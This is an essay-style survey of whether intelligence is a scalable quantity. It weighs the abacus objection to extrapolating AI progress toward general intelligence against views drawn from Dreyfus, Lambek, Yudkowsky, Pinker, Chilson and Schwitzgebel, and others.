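# Whether intelligence is a quantity that scales, and the abacus objection to extrapolating AI toward general intelligence

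## What it means to say that intelligence scales

An abacus is a frame of rods with sliding beads, and one of the oldest aids to calculation. On the modern Japanese kind, each rod stands for one decimal digit. It has one bead worth five and four worth one each, so it can show any digit from 0 to 9. Two rods can show numbers up to 99, three up to 999, and *n* rods up to 10ⁿ − 1. The usual frame has thirteen rods, enough for any whole number below ten trillion, and some frames have 31.

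Each rod added to an abacus multiplies the range of numbers it can hold by ten. The user still adds two numbers the same way on every rod, carrying one to the left whenever a digit passes nine. An abacus a kilometre long could hold numbers too large for any practical use, but it would still only do arithmetic.

Some critics of AI forecasts raise the abacus objection. They argue that enlarging a narrow capability, like adding rods to an abacus, gives more of the same capability and never general intelligence. The forecasts they criticize start from a record of steep improvement. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) writes that three years after OpenAI called its models good at grade-school mathematics, it announced that they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Anyone who projects that trend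 forward will expect large gains in the next three years, but the critics doubt that it leads to general intelligence.

Forecasters also tend to speak of intelligence in amounts, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, collects two examples. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A base-ten logarithm rises by one each time its input grows tenfold, so on Altman's formula ten times the resources adds one step of intelligence, and a hundred times adds two. Similarly, an abacus needs one more rod for each tenfold increase in the range of numbers it can hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, ranked successive models by school grade, from preschooler to bright high-school pupil, and extended the line to project general AI by 2027. Brock objects that nobody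 has shown there is a single line to extend.

### The basic terms

Narrow intelligence is competence at a fixed set of tasks. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program's intelligence is narrow because it cannot plan a dinner, even if it can beat every human player. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an AI system general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks, which chatbots have done for years. They reserve "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. People who disagree about whether AI is "general" yet may have different thresholds in mind.

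A model is the program at the core of an AI system. The leading models are neural networks, layers of simple connected units in which each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights in a process called training. In the main stage of training a language model, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (or fragment of a word). The algorithm compares those probabilities with the word that came next and computes an error, the loss. This is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right word. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is one half, and 2.30 when *p* is one tenth. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the step over billions or trillions of examples. According to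 Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Computing power, or "compute", covers those chips and the calculations they carry out.

Scaling a model means increasing its computing power, data or size (roughly, the number of its weights) while keeping its basic design. Loss, the model's error rate at guessing text, falls so regularly under scaling that researchers can predict it with a fitted formula called a scaling law. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely, for regular relationships between such inputs and a model's "performance or capabilities". This looser use can obscure the fact that a lower loss means a model predicts text better, not necessarily that it can do some new kind of work.

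Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, to measure what a model can do. The scores can greatly overstate how useful a model is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Designers often calibrate a benchmark to earlier AI rather than to people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark.

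### AI in December 2026

The chatbots of 2023 are a poor guide to the systems now in dispute. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was a record. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, which took thirty hours.

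In a debate about generality, a system's range matters more than any single feat. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tried the same model on jobs with little in common. He asked it to turn a small light-up keyboard into a games console. He could find no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, for which it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It also rebuilt, as a website, a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. If the abacus comparison holds, it now has to hold for a system that can do all of these jobs.

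Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI by a modest definition, which is being as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer. He stopped the business experiment before learning whether the model could run the company it had planned. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and it did not identify the problem until he complained. Epoch AI found similar limits when it tried models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme for tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

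Many writers call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The weaknesses have changed quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed counting the objects in an image among the tasks that leading systems got wrong. By November, in Mollick's experience, simple errors were no longer the problem, and the remaining gaps had become harder to describe.

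### Three questions that the debate runs together

"Intelligence scales" sounds like one claim. It contains at least three, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

Intelligence may not be an amount in the way that length is. A two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks end to end, so "twice as long" has a clear meaning. The meaning of "twice as intelligent" is much less clear, and even "more intelligent" can be unclear when one system is better at some tasks and worse at others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall Epoch index. It scored a record 170 on mathematics alone but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Giving software engineering enough extra weight in the index would reverse the overall order without any change in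 either model.

O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* asks whether AGI is just task-based AI for *N* tasks, with *N* large enough. If so, generality is the ability to do every task on a long list, and each new benchmark result is a small part of it. Otherwise, general intelligence requires something more than the ability to do any list of tasks, most obviously a way of coping with a task that is not on the list.

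One claim about scaling is that enlarging a model and giving it more of the same input produces general intelligence. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimates that about half a trillion dollars has been bet on this claim and argues that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI. A believer in scaling takes the opposite view in *Will scaling work*, an imagined exchange. The believer is astonished that enlarging a model whose basic structure fits in a few hundred lines of code would have produced a human-level mind if only the internet were much bigger. On this view, the shortage of data is just a practical nuisance.

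Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer, rather than from size alone. Recent progress therefore does not come only from more of "the same input." A general system built by this mixed route would be weaker evidence for pure scaling than one built by increasing size and data alone, and a failure of pure scaling would not show that the mixed route must fail.

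The answers are independent of one another. Suppose scaling produced two systems that could each learn any office job within a day, one quicker at law and the other at engineering. Scaling would have caused generality, but there might still be no single number by which to rank the two systems' intelligence.

Height, conversely, is clearly a quantity, and food adds to it while a child is growing, but no amount of food makes an adult taller. Intelligence could likewise be measurable and still stop increasing with more computing power.

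Suppose engineers wrote ten thousand separate programs by hand, one for each kind of mental work that people do. If being general only means having a long enough list of abilities, the programs together are general, even though scaling had no part in making them.

Writers who agree that intelligence is not a single quantity can still disagree about the future of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, holds that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and concludes that the future holds no AGI, "just better and better gadgets". *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also answers no, but argues that humans outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not one number, and that AI could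 outclass humans in a similar way. Both the forecast of gadgets and the forecast of superintelligence therefore need a further premise, because denying that intelligence is a single quantity is not enough to establish what larger models will do.

### Three positions

According to the abacus objection, a narrow capability remains narrow however much it is scaled up, and a general mind needs something different in kind.

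Others reject the linear model of intelligence, which places all minds on one line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, infer that an AI system could have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at something obvious. They also infer that an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad abilities.

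The remaining position is that enough quantity produces a difference in kind. Its defenders expect that a simple design, given enough data and computing power, will gain abilities its smaller versions lacked and eventually become general, even though no one built generality into it.

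## The abacus objection and its strongest forms

Put as a list of premises, the abacus objection is short:

1. Scaling a system enlarges what the system already does.
2. General intelligence differs in kind from any narrow capability, however large that capability becomes.
3. So scaling a narrow system does not produce general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold and the system is narrow to begin with. A defender of scaling might say that the argument does not apply to a model that can write games for a keyboard and plan a newsletter business, because such a model does not look narrow. Critics answer that the model applies the same underlying skill to every subject. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that current models turn every problem into one of learning patterns in language.

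It is unclear who first said that adding zeros to an abacus will not produce a mind. The wording is slightly odd, because an abacus shows zero as a rod at rest. The statistician William Briggs uses a closely matching image in *Machines Can’t Learn (Universals)*, where he keeps adding beads to an imaginary abacus and still has a pile of wood. Other critics had made much the same argument decades earlier with different images.

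### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared such predictions with the record and found, in one area after another, quick success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns. The chess program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but the researchers had mainly learned how complicated syntax and meaning are.

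The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. With the moon overhead, a man at the top of a twenty-metre tree is twenty metres closer to it, but he can climb no higher. Dreyfus later called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. An early success is a first step only if more steps like it lead to the goal, and the success itself is no evidence that they do.

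Dreyfus saw two possible explanations for the slowdown. AI might be on a continuum, like a spacecraft approaching the speed of light, for which each gain in speed takes more energy than the last, or it might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree. He argued for the discontinuity, partly from chess. A human player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then "counts out" the possible moves. The programs could only count out. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 positions, and looking eight ahead means examining more than 650 billion. People seemed to consider fewer than a hundred. Dreyfus concluded that people were doing something other than fast counting, and that programs would never achieve it by counting more.

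Dreyfus was wrong about what counting could do in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's prediction had come true thirty years late, largely through a scaled-up version of the method Dreyfus had thought hopeless. But Deep Blue could only play chess, which fits the objection well. Roitblat points out that some people had expected winning at chess to take general intelligence, but the successful programs reduced the game to the much simpler problem of searching a tree of moves.

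Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected to the way Dreyfus argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), complaining about people who settle questions about machines by introspection. Being human does not feel like being a computer, but that tells us little about the processes that produce the feeling. The complaint is only partly fair to Dreyfus, who also relied on transcripts of players thinking aloud. Still, a transcript records what the player noticed, and almost any kind of process could have made the player notice it.

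The comparison with the tree is most useful as a warning that early success cannot rule out a gap between narrow and general intelligence. It does not show that the gap exists. To argue that it does, Dreyfus relied heavily on the stagnation of the early 1960s. Critics in 2026 cannot do the same, because AI systems are improving quickly on most of the tests people give them. This improvement is still compatible with a gap, since a climber also makes steady progress until the top of the tree.

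### Skyscrapers, bridges and alien minds

The physicist David Deutsch has compared the hope of creating general AI without first understanding how it would work to the hope that skyscrapers will learn to fly if we build them tall enough. Height does not produce lift, and Deutsch thinks size cannot make up for engineers' lack of an explanation of general intelligence. A reader of Briggs used a similar image for the opposite purpose. Someone in the year 800 could have correctly observed that a carved bird will not fly however much wood you add to it, and wrongly concluded that only living things can fly. People eventually found a design that worked. Such arguments therefore count at most against size as the route to general AI, and leave open whether machines can get there by another route.

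In his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Erik Larson makes the stronger claim that success on narrow problems brings general intelligence no closer. *Isn't It Time for an Artificial Intelligence Reality Check?*, a 2021 review of the book in Mind Matters, presents his point as that futurists assume a bridge from narrow applications to general intelligence where none exists. Larson traces the mistake to Alan Turing, who in his view reduced intelligence to problem-solving and left out its dependence on a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Larson prefers to call the achievements of AI "human-task simulation".

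Dreyfus's warning requires only that nobody knows whether the steps lead to the goal, whereas Larson's position requires knowing that they do not. That position is hard to reconcile with his other complaint, that major theoretical obstacles to general intelligence remain unsolved. Without a theory of general intelligence, it is difficult to say which engineering successes are irrelevant to it.

Critics can avoid this problem by naming something specific that AI lacks, but such examples soon become outdated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that the recent successes of AI were not at all like the independent, general agents he had always wanted to build. As evidence, he said that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Models now read the code of whole applications and write new ones. Critics could reply that progress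 on code was not progress toward general intelligence, but if they say this after every success, their objection no longer yields any predictions.

In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi tries to keep the objection testable. Bakshi lists twenty-three structural constraints on general intelligence and sorts them by level of description: computational, evolutionary, legal and economic. One constraint is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. An AI researcher asks whether a model's internal symbols connect to anything except other symbols, while a lawyer notes that an agent without that connection could not be a witness or sign a contract. Bakshi argues that no level reduces to another, so an advance in computation is not an advance on the other levels, and scaling alone cannot produce AGI. Bakshi then makes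 five predictions, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it.

The argument is weakest where it moves from how something can be described to what can cause it. Nobody can define money in physical terms, because coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's database share no physical property that other things lack, but a mint still makes money by entirely physical means. Similarly, a change in computation might produce an understanding of contracts even if that understanding can't be defined in computational terms. Bakshi also allows that some of the constraints may reduce to others, or that architectures already under development may resolve them.

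In 2021 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a Dreyfus-like argument that one of the fallacies of AI research is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. By August 2026 she was emphasizing a more cautious argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and thinks researchers lack adequate methods for studying its cognition. She suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither group can explain how it reached an answer.

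She also draws a lesson from Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. A psychologist eventually found that Hans could not add and was watching his questioners, who relaxed slightly when he reached the right number. If AI systems can similarly score well without the ability a test is meant to measure, their scores may greatly overstate their generality. But critics who cannot measure machine cognition also have no basis for saying that it remains narrow.

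### More answers and a better method

Clever Hans had a method that worked only when someone who knew the answer stood in front of him. Roitblat argues more generally that passing a test doesn't show that a system has a general method, because a system whose method works only on that test would pass too. Inferring a general method from the pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring that it rained because the grass is wet.

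His example is a puzzle about a chessboard. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 32 dominoes can cover the board's 64 squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. One approach is to try arrangements until one works or none is left. A full board alone has more than 12 million possible coverings, so this is best done by computer. The other approach is to look at the colours. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and cannot cover the cut board.

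Both approaches give the right answer, but the search covers only this board, and a larger board needs a new, longer search. The colour argument works for boards of every size, and mathematicians use it on many other tiling problems. Speeding up the search a millionfold would let someone solve more boards but bring them no closer to noticing the colours. This is probably the most convincing illustration of what critics mean by a difference in kind, because we can compare the search with the better method.

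Roitblat also claimed in February 2025 that current models could report such insights when people had already published them, but could not solve insight problems that nobody had solved. Models have since solved open problems in physics and mathematics, so that claim no longer holds. His logical point does not depend on it and still applies to anyone who infers general intelligence from a list of solved problems.

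Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable on the same theme. In it, people can add by instinct, as we can see by instinct, without knowing how they do it. Their pocket calculators look up sums in a table that experts typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred, so entering 200 + 200 returns an error. Researchers have built "Artificial Arithmeticians" for limited ranges of numbers, and the best experts think it will take at least a century for a machine to add as well as a twelve-year-old.

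The table scales badly. It needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries to cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 100, a million for numbers up to 999, and 10²⁰ for numbers of up to ten digits. Even the largest of these tables has no entry for an eleven-digit number. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works on numbers of any length. However many sums the table stores, it doesn't contain the rule for carrying, although someone who studied the table might work the rule out.

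Some researchers in the parable want to store more facts, or to have the machine collect sums from the web. Others want computers to match the brain's computing power, which they expect to happen on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Another would train neural networks to do arithmetic without anyone understanding how they do it. Yudkowsky presents all of these proposals as ways of avoiding the real problem, which is that the researchers do not know what addition is.

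He is equally critical of the pessimists, who say that arithmetic is beyond human understanding or that a machine could only simulate it. They are wrong because addition is easy to mechanize once somebody has the method. The parable therefore supports the premise that adding more of the same does not produce generality, but not the idea that machines cannot achieve it.

### How far beads can go

Briggs thinks general intelligence is out of reach for AI. He imagines an abacus with enough beads, levers and steam-driven gears to translate Chinese into Nepali. One arrangement of beads stands for a Chinese word, and the machinery slides other beads into the arrangement that stands for its Nepali equivalent. The abacus even learns, in a weak sense, by moving a bead up after each success and down after each failure, and trying new settings to raise the count. He says a neural network is the same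 thing with smaller, faster parts.

Briggs then asks what would make this abacus understand that if A is greater than B, and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. Any part an engineer built for this would consist of more beads and slides, and the abacus would understand no more than before.

Briggs is writing about understanding rather than competence. He allows that his abacus could learn any task that does not require an intellect, and that on wheels it could simulate an animal. A machine that did every office job well but understood nothing might still count as AGI under definitions based only on performance. The argument also seems to rule out understanding in brains too. One of his readers asked whether it would make a difference if the abacus were made of flesh and blood, since a brain, looked at part by part, is a collection of cells. Briggs can reply that the human intellect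 is not a purely material process, but his argument then depends entirely on that belief, and the number of beads is irrelevant.

Another reader, Sander van der Wal, made the more practical objection that nothing in an abacus moves the beads. The user moves them and knows when to carry. In a computer, part of the machine's state is a program that determines the next state. An ordinary abacus is therefore closer to a notepad than to a calculator, since it stores numbers for someone who can already add.

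The mathematician Joachim Lambek (1961), in *How to Program an Infinite Abacus*, worked out what happens when an abacus has a program. His simplified abacus has unlimited places to put beads and an unlimited supply of beads. A place with seven beads holds the number seven, since there are no rods or decimal digits. The machine can only add one bead to a given place, or remove one if the place is not empty. A program is a finite list of these instructions that also specifies where to start, when to stop and which instruction comes next. After an attempt to remove a bead, the next instruction can depend on whether there was a bead to remove.

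One of Lambek's examples uses two places, X and Y:

| Instruction | Action | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 2 |
| 2 | Take one bead from X | 3 if there was a bead, 4 if X was empty |
| 3 | Put one bead in Y | 2 |
| 4 | Stop | none |

Suppose X holds two beads and Y holds three. Instruction 2 takes a bead from X, which leaves one, and instruction 3 puts a bead in Y, which makes four. The program goes back to instruction 2, takes the last bead from X and brings Y up to five. On the next attempt X is empty, so the program stops with the sum of 2 and 3 in Y. The same four lines would add two million and three million, given enough beads and time.

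Multiplication needs no new kind of part. The program uses two more places, Z for the answer and T for temporary storage, which both start empty. For each bead that the program takes from X, it moves the beads of Y one at a time into T, adding a bead to Z for each one, and then moves them all back from T to Y. When X is empty, Z holds the product. With two beads in X and three in Y, the program goes through Y twice and leaves six beads in Z.

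Lambek proved that programs of this kind can compute every recursive function, meaning every function on whole numbers that can be built by fixed rules from a few trivial ones, such as adding one. On the standard view, these include everything that any step-by-step procedure can calculate. Abacus programs have the same limits as every other computer. For example, none can examine an arbitrary program and always determine whether it computes a function at all. Z. A. Melzak, whose machine Lambek adapted, noted in *An Informal Arithmetical Approach to Computability and Computation* (1961) that most automatic computers are equivalent to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any program, if they have indefinitely large storage.

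So the comparison fails if we take it literally. Beads can do anything that data-centre chips can do, though far more slowly. The difference between a children's toy and a universal computer is control, meaning the rules that determine which bead moves next. Size matters much less, because extra rods without a program add only storage. Lambek points out that each function needs only a fixed, finite number of places, however large the numbers in them become.

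A critic can accept all of this and reply that computability is not intelligence. Lambek's theorem guarantees that a program exists for each computable function, but it doesn't provide a way to find the program, and finding it may be the part that takes intelligence. Lambek found the programs in his examples himself. The theorem also doesn't show that general intelligence is computable. It is consistent with Dreyfus's denial that digital computers could reproduce several of the ways people process information, and with Briggs's denial that any machine can grasp a universal truth.

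The reply is correct, but it changes the objection. The claim that beads are only beads, however many there are, is no longer a reason to doubt that a machine could be generally intelligent. The critic needs another reason to think that no program would make a machine generally intelligent, or that scaling is a poor way to find one that would.

### What changes when a model grows

Adding a rod to an abacus does not change the procedure for addition. The objection's most doubtful premise is that scaling a model likewise only enlarges what it already does. Developers usually train a larger model's weights from scratch. These weights both store what the model has learned and determine what it does with its input, so in Lambek's terms they are both the beads and the program. A larger model may therefore learn a different procedure for the same task.

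Roitblat plays down the importance of training. He lists seventeen things that people contribute to a generative AI model, including the training data, the number of layers and the choice of problem, but only one that the machine contributes, the adjustment of parameters (the weights). He is right that people do a great deal of the work, but adjusting parameters can be a bigger change than it sounds. Lambek also writes his adding program as a small table of numbers that determine which instruction comes next. If we change one number so that the program returns to instruction 2 after taking a bead from X, skipping instruction 3, it empties X and leaves Y unchanged instead of adding them.

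Training could in principle also change a network in the other direction, from a table of answers to a method. A network learning sums can lower its loss by memorizing them. If the sums are varied enough, it will run out of room, because a table for ten-digit addition alone would need 10²⁰ entries, while a method such as carrying takes up very little. A larger network might be less likely to make this change, because it has more room to memorize, but the outcome also depends on the data and the training. Researchers have found small networks that learned a general method for a form of addition without anyone programming it in. The proposal in *Artificial Addition* to train networks without understanding arithmetic was therefore less foolish than Yudkowsky made it look.

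Addition is a narrow skill, however, and a network that learns to carry has not gained general intelligence. A critic can accept that training changes a network's procedures and still doubt that the new ones generalize very far. Marcus takes roughly this position in *Breaking news*, arguing that neural networks have trouble generalizing beyond the space around their training examples. More data enlarges that space, but he thinks some cases will always fall outside it.

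In this form the objection is about how networks learn, and experiments can test it, for instance by checking whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The simplest test again uses sums. Suppose a network trained only on three-digit numbers adds them perfectly but fails at four digits. It has then learned something closer to a table than to a method, and no one could have told this from its perfect score on three digits.

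## The view that intelligence has no single scale

People who make the abacus objection treat general intelligence as a single goal and deny that scaling will reach it. Other critics doubt that there is a single goal. They think "more intelligent" has no one meaning that covers a calculator, a crow and a chatbot, so a forecast that AI will reach "human level" and then pass it is badly defined, whether or not scaling works.

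*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, is the fullest recent case for this view. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model of intelligence. The usual version of that model puts narrow AI near the bottom of a single line because it does only a few things, however well. AGI is level with people, and superintelligence is above them at practically everything. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI moving along this path, starting below the human baseline, reaching it, and later surpassing the combined intellect of humanity.

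"Linear" here describes the ranking of minds, not the speed of growth. People who predict an "intelligence explosion" often expect exponential growth, but intelligence can grow exponentially only if minds can be ordered from less to more intelligent.

### The trouble with "human level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that people move the human standard whenever machines reach it. Mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until computers achieved it. The standard is also vague. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight, and combines a system's weighted scores into one number. The system might get 3.56, but there will always be another scoring model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result.

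Another objection is that there is no good reason to use people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, so AI could be measured against apes instead. People learn language easily, but they have little working memory and reason poorly about abstract propositions. They also depend on a narrow range of environments, since almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares the human-centred view to the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and treats AI as another "planet" of intelligence that people can now explore.

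Of these complaints, vagueness is the hardest to answer, because it remains even after everyone has agreed on the list of tasks. People may have moved the standard because they learned that winning at chess takes less general ability than they had supposed. And a human-centred standard is the right one for some questions. Anyone who wants to know whether AI will take over office work has to ask about the tasks that office workers do, even if those tasks have no special place among all possible tasks.

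Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the deeper cause of the vagueness is that no unified general intelligence lies behind the scores. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude much of what human minds do, but including it seems to make general intelligence a bundle that we have put together ourselves. They propose defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.

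On this definition, every mind is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two. This creates a difficulty for forecasters and also for the abacus objection, which depends on general intelligence differing in kind from narrow capability. Someone who accepts both the definition and the objection has to explain why scaling up narrow capability could not produce general intelligence if the two differ only in degree.

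### Weights and partial orders

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Systems A, B and C have taken tests of two abilities:

| System | First ability | Second ability | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 70 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 65 to 60. With a weight of 0.3 on the first ability and 0.7 on the second, B wins by 60 to 55. If the first ability has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, A scores 40 + 50*w* and B always scores 60, so A is ahead when *w* is more than 0.4. We can't tell from the test results whether *w* should be more than 0.4.

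C, however, beats A by 5 points on the first ability and 30 on the second, and beats B by 35 and 10. Any average with positive weights therefore ranks C first, so we can tell that C is better without agreeing on the weights.

Mathematicians call an arrangement like this a partial order. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. C ranks above both A and B, but neither A nor B ranks above the other. A and B are not tied either, because any improvement in one would break a tie, and raising A's first score from 90 to 91 still leaves them unranked. The linear model requires a total order, in which any two systems are either tied or ranked one above the other.

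Ordinary comparisons often work like a partial order. Scott Alexander points out in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on any test of strength, but there may be no objective answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting weights. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we can't necessarily say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

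How often such comparisons rank one system above another depends on whether abilities are correlated. If a separate coin toss decided which of two systems was better at each ability, one system would be better at both of two abilities half the time. With ten abilities, one system would be better at all ten only once in 512 comparisons, so almost every pair would be unranked.

Alexander defends the word "intelligence" on the grounds that abilities go together. On the SAT, an American college entrance test, verbal and mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76, and nobody thinks "strength" is a meaningless word. He accepts that we should drop the word "strength" if arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated. Chilson and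 Schwitzgebel expect the human pattern of correlations to be a poor guide to AI, while Alexander notes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, beat its predecessors on both halves of the SAT. The dispute is partly factual, since researchers can measure whether one general factor runs through the abilities of AI models.

### Odd errors and high scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe minds as more familiar or more strange depending on how much they work like ours. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body and needs to find food and mates, as we do. AI has neither an animal's body nor an animal's evolutionary history, so they regard it as the strangest intelligence people have met.

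They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", whose abilities are uneven. Such a system would have to get worse at its best skills to match a normal person. Schneider warns that anyone who expects an AI that behaves just like a human to signal that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard. AI might surpass people at most things without ever having resembled them.

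If AI is strange in this way, a strange error is weak evidence against its general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make the program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics concluded that such programs had never learned what the labels mean. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Because the programs classify pictures differently from people, they make different mistakes.

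If intelligence has many dimensions, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has shown only that it has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, which is why optical illusions fool them, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The mistake would place the system far below us only if intelligence had a single scale, because no human adult would make it.

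The same reasoning undermines arguments from high scores. Language models do better than the average person on IQ tests. In people, skill at such puzzles may go along with broader abilities, but that link need not hold for machines. A pocket calculator's speed at arithmetic tells you nothing about what else it can do, even though a person's speed may tell you a little. Steven Pinker makes the point more bluntly in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, his second exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog. Some IQ tests include remembering strings of digits, he notes, and in the 1970s a few lines of code could already do that far better than any human. If superintelligence meant a sky-high IQ score, Pinker says, we would have had it for decades.

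This is good advice for both sides, but it applies only to single errors and single tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality by breadth, so failures on many unrelated tasks count against a system's generality, and successes count in its favour. Mollick's mixture of jobs, from programming a keyboard to reconstructing a literature course, is better evidence of generality than any IQ score. Strange errors can still be harmful, so a hospital that uses an image classifier has to care about its blind spots, whatever they imply about its intelligence.

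### Intelligence for what?

Pinker thinks it makes no sense to call anything intelligent without specifying a goal and an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win but stupid for one bribed to lose, or intelligent under professional rules but stupid under college rules. He therefore expects better gadgets instead of AGI, and regards the idea of general intelligence as either circular or mystical.

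Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admits that he has no definition of general intelligence and instead gives the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He argues that such an AI is possible in principle if the brain is a kind of computer, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. He then adds fast copies of other scientists and artists, and suggests that together they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth.

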